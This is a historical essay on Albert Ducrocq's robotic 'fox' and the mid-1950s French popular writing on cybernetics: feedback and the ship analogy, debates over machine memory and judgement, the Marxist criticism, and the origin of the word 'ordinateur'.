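The journalist Jean-Claude Soum described the machines in his article *Robots will invade Paris!* (1954). A reprint dates it to 1951, but the article recommends *L'Ère des robots*, published in 1953, and announces a show that a radio magazine reported in June 1954. Soum interviewed Jean Dussailly, an electronics engineer and friend of Ducrocq's who had built a remote-controlled robot called Anatole.

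Dussailly said that, besides Job, Ducrocq had built three small "vixens", which were lighter and faster. They were probably the machines named Barbara, Cesare and Felapton, after medieval names for valid forms of logical argument. Dussailly had watched them move around Ducrocq's dining room, avoiding the furniture and going round the foot of the table. Two of them met, seemed to observe and sniff each other, circled, and suddenly parted. Ducrocq watched, puzzled, without intervening. According to Dussailly, Ducrocq could not predict what they would do.

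This is useful evidence that the machines ran without an operator and could surprise their builder, but weaker evidence of anything like a cerebral act. When two machines react to each other, each movement by one changes what the other senses, and small differences in position or battery charge can quickly lead to different results. Grey Walter's tortoises produced complicated exchanges of this kind with very simple circuits. Photographs suggest that the vixens resembled the tortoises, and nobody has found a description of the vixens' circuits that would show whether they had Job's kind of memory. Dussailly was also an enthusiastic witness. In the same conversation, he told Soum that Ashby's homeostat would one day rule people.

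### A scale model and a people of slaves

Ducrocq called the fox an elementary scale model, both in what it perceived and in how it judged, and did not claim to have built anything close to a human brain. He wrote that its two light-sensitive cells were very poor equipment beside the 140 million cells of the human retina, and that a brain had some 10 billion neurons. He compared the number of parts but did not discuss whether a brain might also work differently from the fox, and he wrote as though better components would close much of the gap.

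Ducrocq was optimistic because those components were improving. He recalled the automata that the eighteenth-century inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had built without electricity, including a mechanical duck with 400 parts in a single wing and a hissing snake that struck at Cleopatra's breast on stage. Engineers could now make tubes the size of a pea, and much smaller transistors would follow. Ducrocq therefore hoped that people would soon build electronic brains the size of a human brain, which would make his own tinkering look disconcertingly poor.

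Ducrocq's forecast is about physical size. ENIAC weighed 30 tons, so an electronic brain small enough to fit inside a skull would have been an extraordinary advance in 1954, even if it could do no more than ENIAC. Ducrocq does not say that such a machine would match human intelligence, although he expected "true miracles" from the electronic animals that carried it.

He hoped these animals could serve, among other uses, as working analogies for studying the nervous system, but his account reports no experiment in which he compared the fox with a living animal. Some of his contemporaries were less enthusiastic. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, a mathematician who published an introduction to cybernetics in 1954, set aside the "electronic menagerie" in a passage that Diner quotes in *Art et cybernétique*.

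The second use was work. Ducrocq expected calculating machines and electronic brains to take over more and more intellectual operations, and he thought it inevitable that the earth would also fill with robots able to move and act. They would be "a people of slaves", of many "races", and would carry out any physical task that humans gave them. The image was close to the engineering vocabulary of the day. Johnson (2014) shows in *‘French’ Cybernetics* that French writers explained *asservissement*, the relation between a command and the servomechanism that carries it out, in terms of a master who gives orders and a slave who does the tiring work.

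Ducrocq presents these robots as an extension of his artificial animals, but the fox was not designed to obey. Its most original part, the caractériel, changed how it responded to the same situation over time, and Ducrocq gave it no task that it could do well or badly. The caractériel would have been of little use in a robot meant to carry out orders reliably, unless the changes could be made to depend on how well the robot did its work.

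## What calculating machines could and could not do: Ducrocq and his French contemporaries, 1953–1955

To carry out orders reliably, a robot must detect and correct its own errors. Ducrocq explained how machines do this in *Découverte de la cybernétique* ("Discovering cybernetics", 1955). It is the best documented of his popular books, because Johnson studied it alongside two other French introductions, de Latil's *Introduction à la cybernétique, la pensée artificielle* (1953) and Guilbaud's *La cybernétique* (1954). Ducrocq had built his electronic fox and written *L'Ère des robots* since publishing *Appareils et cerveaux électroniques*, so the 1955 book cannot show what he had told Hachette's readers in 1952.

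All three authors pointed out that Wiener was not the first to use the word "cybernetics". The physicist André-Marie Ampère had used *cybernétique* in 1834 for a part of the science of government. Ducrocq also named French forerunners of the ideas behind cybernetics, among them Descartes, who compared animals to machines, and the physiologist Claude Bernard, who wrote about the body's internal environment. The word comes from the Greek for "steersman", and Ducrocq used a ship to explain the new science.

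### The captain, the pilot and the helmsman

Ducrocq divides the control of the ship among three people. The captain decides where it should go and tells the pilot. The pilot works out the actions that will take it there, which Ducrocq calls the programme, and gives orders to the helmsman, who carries them out. Up to this point information travels in only one direction.

Real ships drift, so the pilot also has to watch where the ship goes, compare this with the planned course and send the helmsman corrections. Suppose the plan is to sail due north for six hours, and a current pushes the ship one mile east every hour. If the pilot gives only the first order, the ship ends up six miles off course. If the pilot checks after an hour, the ship is one mile off, and an order to steer slightly west of north will start to bring it back. The pilot can repeat the check as often as necessary and does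 not have to know about the current beforehand.

Ducrocq called the difference between the planned and the actual course the *écart* (deviation). His diagram of the system shows the feedback loop in dotted lines. According to Johnson, Ducrocq thought that only control with such a loop was truly cybernetic.

Control without a feedback loop can still have enormous effects, because an order needs very little energy. In Ducrocq's example, a candle flame shines on a photoelectric cell. With the right amplifiers and relays, the cell's signal could set off a hydrogen bomb. By his test, this chain is not cybernetic, because nothing in it compares the result with an aim.

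Ducrocq wrote that one person can serve as captain, pilot and helmsman, in turn or all at once. A machine can also fill some of these posts. An aircraft's automatic pilot senses any deviation from the set course and corrects it. This is harder than steering a ship because an aircraft moves in three dimensions and a deviation in one axis causes a deviation in another. According to Ducrocq, a pilot in 1930 still handled an aeroplane much as a rider handles a horse. Twenty-five years later, radar and other electronic equipment did part of the perceiving and judging.

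Guilbaud had used the image of the ship a year before Ducrocq, with a quotation from the eighteenth-century navigator Bougainville, who said that a pilot's job was to see that the helmsmen followed the captain's route exactly. Ducrocq may have taken the image from Guilbaud, but Wiener's term "cybernetics" could have suggested it to both of them.

### Automatic, but not cybernetic

A calculating machine does poorly on Ducrocq's test. Johnson reports that de Latil considered it automatic but not properly cybernetic, because a rigid programme determines everything it does, and cites a passage in Ducrocq's book for the same view. If the machine calculates a shell's path from a wrong figure for the wind, it will quickly produce a wrong answer and receive no information about where the shell lands.

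This leads to the surprising result that the ball governor of a steam engine is cybernetic and ENIAC, for all its speed, is not. De Latil's scale of "degrees of automatism" started at zero with the hand tool, and he placed calculating machines fairly low on it. The ranking is reasonable if "cybernetic" describes how a machine controls itself, not how powerful or useful it is.

The line is less clear for a machine that can test its own results. Suppose a calculating machine has to find the square root of 10 and starts with a guess of 3. It squares 3 and gets 9, which is 1 too small. It then divides 10 by 3 and averages the result with 3, which gives about 3.1667. The square of that is about 10.028, which is 0.028 too large. One more round gives 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. At each step the machine compares its result with the target and uses the difference to decide whether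 to go on, much as the pilot does.

Ducrocq could have answered that this loop never leaves the machine, while the pilot looks at a real ship. That difference is real, but it depends on what people connect to the machine. The same calculating machine could do the pilot's job if it were connected to instruments that measure the ship's position and to a motor that turns the rudder.

Guilbaud's account fits such cases better. He contrasted machines with rigid programmes, such as clockwork, punched-card looms and player pianos, with machines that adjust to outside conditions. But he saw these less as two classes than as a progression from the first to the second, as designers add layers of regulation, each subordinate to another.

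### From Pascal's wheels to electric pulses

Ducrocq called his chapter on calculating machines "La Calculatrice instruit l'homme" ("The calculator teaches man"). He argued that the basic principles of mechanical calculation had not changed since Pascal invented his machine in 1642. In the early twentieth century electric motors began to turn the gears, and later machines replaced the gears with electrical pulses. Johnson notes that Ducrocq and de Latil both attributed the new machines' speed to the electron's low inertia. A metal wheel has to start and stop for every digit, while an electron's inertia is, as de Latil put it, practically nil on a human scale.

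Ducrocq's claim of continuity between Pascal's machine and electronic ones is fair for the arithmetic, since both add digits and carry. It is less convincing for the machines that stored their instructions in memory, because Pascal's machine had nothing comparable.

The book had a 20-page appendix on the world's calculating machines, and of the three authors Ducrocq probably knew the most about the technology. He noticed that production in the Western countries was growing geometrically, with most of the machines in the United States and England, and predicted that the number in use worldwide would double every two years. At that rate, 500 machines would become 16,000 in ten years. He was forecasting only the number of machines, not their speed or whether any of them would think.

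Ducrocq and de Latil both knew that France was behind. Ducrocq pointed to a significant gap with what he called the Anglo-Saxon bloc. De Latil tended to present the lag as a virtue. He criticised the "gigantism" of American machines and preferred the finesse of European science, citing Couffignal, the organiser of the 1951 conference, as his example. Couffignal was a poor choice, because his preference for powerful calculating units over stored programmes held French computing back during the 1950s.

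### The worker as a link in the loop

Ducrocq's history of machines begins with the human body and the sharp flint. With a tool, a person applies the body's energy selectively to an object. A machine transforms energy from another source into a form suited to a particular action. Until the end of the eighteenth century, that source was still human or natural power, but steam engines and later electric motors freed machines from this dependence.

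Engineers then linked machines together so that one command would start a whole series of movements. Every mechanical link is slightly loose, and in a long chain the looseness adds up until the work is no longer precise. Where precision mattered, factories therefore broke the chain and put a worker at the break. The worker compared the work with the plan by eye and guided the machine to correct any errors. People now steered the machines, like a ship's helmsman, instead of powering them.

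Ducrocq considered it a kind of mistreatment to employ a person as a mere link in a control loop. He wrote that this had seemed necessary only because nobody could see another way to do the work, and electronic feedback now offered one. He expected the second half of the century to bring "true liberation", with factories that regulated themselves. Johnson points out that de Latil had a similar chapter on factories without people.

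This is a stronger case for automation than the "people of slaves" in Ducrocq's account of his fox, because it starts from a fault in existing jobs. It explains why someone might be glad to lose such a job, but not how that person would then earn a living.

### De Latil against machine memory and judgement

De Latil, the science correspondent of *Le Figaro*, believed in thinking machines less than his title, *La pensée artificielle*, suggests. Johnson calls the French title, which became *Thinking by Machine* in the 1956 English translation, something of a rhetorical trap. De Latil held that the thought in a machine came from people, and he called the machine a "recorder of thought", meaning that people work out the reasoning and the machine then takes charge of it.

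He argued that it would be a mistake, and anthropomorphism, to credit even future machines with attention, memory, judgement or imagination. He also refused to speak of a machine's "errors", insisting that machines do not make them, and preferred "deviation". He thought calculating machines seemed so astonishing because they were the newest electronic machines and did work that humans do with their brains. He expected the astonishment to last only a few more years.

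This objection applies to the way Ducrocq had described his fox. It is convincing against "judgement", since the fox's relay only compared a current with limits built into the circuit. It is weaker against "memory", because what the fox met changed a setting in its circuit, and that setting changed what the fox did later. Ducrocq designed the rule for these changes, but he did not decide where the setting would be after an afternoon in his dining room, so the setting was not simply a recording of his own thought. "Memory" is a convenient name for such a lasting trace if the reader does not take it to include the experience of remembering.

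De Latil and Ducrocq also seem to disagree about whether people stay in charge of machines. De Latil dismissed the fear that thinking machines would subjugate humanity, because at every stage people give the machine its programme and set the limits within which it works. Ducrocq wrote that the machine meant to climb the circuit and take over every post in his diagram, which would include the captain's.

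The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A clock that turns down a thermostat at night sets the thermostat's aim and is its captain in that sense, but a person set the clock. Ducrocq may have meant only this kind of captain. If he meant that machines would choose aims that nobody had given them, he needed an argument, and Johnson reports none.

### Guilbaud and the electronic menagerie

Guilbaud was more sarcastic, complaining that some writers confused servomechanisms with mechanical "brains", an easier mistake in French because *servo* and *cerveau* (brain) sound the same. A servomechanism only carries out orders, so on the ship it belongs with the helmsman. Ducrocq did not make this mistake in 1955, since on his ship the person who acts is separate from the people who plan and decide.

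In the passage that Diner quotes, Guilbaud joked that fairs and exhibitions would fear for their reputations without some "cybernetic" attraction. He did not want cybernetics reduced to a superior version of the Concours Lépine, the French inventors' competition. He named nobody in the passage, but Ducrocq's foxes clearly belonged in the "electronic menagerie" with Grey Walter's tortoises.

Scientists had also seen such machines. The programme of the 1951 Paris conference, in the archive of the Computer History Museum (2021), lists Ashby's homeostat and Walter's artificial animals for the same afternoon as a paper by Wiener. Guilbaud's joke is unfair to the menagerie as a whole, because Walter used his tortoises to test an idea about the connections in a brain. It is fairer to Ducrocq, who hoped his fox would help people study the nervous system but reported no experiment in which it did.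 Guilbaud thought that cybernetics, even apart from the menagerie, mixed very serious work with adventurous guesses, and that experience would separate the two.

His mockery did not stop French writers from using "brain" and "thought" in their titles. Monoskop's *Cybernetics*, an online bibliography, includes Couffignal's *Les machines à penser* ("Thinking machines"), published in the same year as Ducrocq's Hachette book, and a 1955 introduction by Paul Cossa whose subtitle runs from the human brain to artificial brains. Ducrocq's vocabulary was thus quite ordinary, and Couffignal, the head of a state calculating laboratory, used similar language in a title.

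### The Marxist criticism of 1953

French Communists rejected much more than the vocabulary. In the spring of 1953, André Lentin published "La Cybernétique: problèmes réels et mystification" ("Cybernetics: real problems and mystification") in the review *La Pensée*. Kolman (1956), in *Co je to kybernetika*, grouped it with "Whom does cybernetics serve?", an attack signed "Materialist" that a Soviet philosophy journal printed later in 1953. Judging by his title, Lentin at least accepted that some of the problems were real.

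Johnson says that the first reactions of French Marxists were extremely negative and stayed so until Soviet policy changed in the mid-1950s. According to Monoskop, the first Soviet article in favour of cybernetics, by three specialists in military computing, appeared in the summer of 1955.

The criticism never grew into a large literature. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, suggests that this was because Marxists still expected the machine to free workers from labour. Ducrocq promised much the same thing. A Marxist could have agreed with him that a worker should not be a link in a control loop, but still questioned who would own the factory after the workers left.

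### Wiener's worries and Ducrocq's optimism

Wiener was much less confident than his French popularisers and worried deeply about what unchecked automation would do to American industry. He had worked on gun aiming during the war, but after the atomic bombings of August 1945 he refused to do any research that might have military uses. French readers could learn about his social views from a translation of *The Human Use of Human Beings* that came out in Paris in 1952.

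The obvious gap in Ducrocq's argument about the factory is unemployment. A worker replaced by a feedback device is no longer a link in the loop but may also lose their wage. The change would liberate workers only if they had other jobs, shorter hours or some share in what the machines produced. Nothing in Johnson's account suggests that Ducrocq addressed this problem.

The French authors also wrote about weapons with little unease. They described guided missiles, pilotless rockets and the calculating machines that worked out their paths as examples of advanced technology, and did not ask whether anyone should build them. De Latil remarked once that the miraculous machines in which cybernetics could show all its resources seemed usable only for "works of death". Carpenter reports that Wiener personally approved the English translation, so he does not seem to have held the general optimism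 against de Latil.

No such remark by Ducrocq is on record. He used his candle and hydrogen bomb to explain amplification, though they could easily have served as a warning about how small a signal might start a catastrophe. Johnson covers three books in 19 pages and could have passed over a sentence or two of doubt, but he was looking for ambivalence like Wiener's and found little in any of the three. The only concern he reports from Ducrocq is that France had too few calculating machines.

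### The word "ordinateur"

Ducrocq still called the machine a *calculatrice* in 1955. That year IBM's French company was looking for a better name as it prepared to deliver its first commercial machine in France, the IBM 650. Its head of publicity consulted a former teacher, Jacques Perret, who taught Latin literature at the Sorbonne. Depecker (2015) reprints Perret's reply of 16 April 1955 in *Que diriez-vous d’ « ordinateur » ?*.

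Perret began by proposing *ordinateur*, roughly "one who puts in order". He had found it in Littré's nineteenth-century dictionary as an adjective for God, who brings order to the world, but thought that this religious use had died out. Among the alternatives he considered, *combinateur* was too close to *combine*, a shady scheme, and *digesteur* suggested digestion. By the end of the letter he leaned towards the feminine *ordinatrice électronique*, because IBM's sorting and tabulating machines already had feminine names, but the company chose *ordinateur*.

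Perret's suggestions describe a machine that arranges, combines or processes material, which is close to what de Latil accepted that it could do, and none refers to a brain or to thinking. But Perret was choosing a product name, and he took no side in his letter on whether machines could think. The older names did not disappear at once. PATSTEC, a French programme that preserves scientific equipment, has the lecture notes from "Calculateurs électroniques", an early Grenoble course on these machines. By 1974 *ordinateur* was well established, and the Robert dictionary also included *ordiner*, the accompanying verb Perret had suggested.
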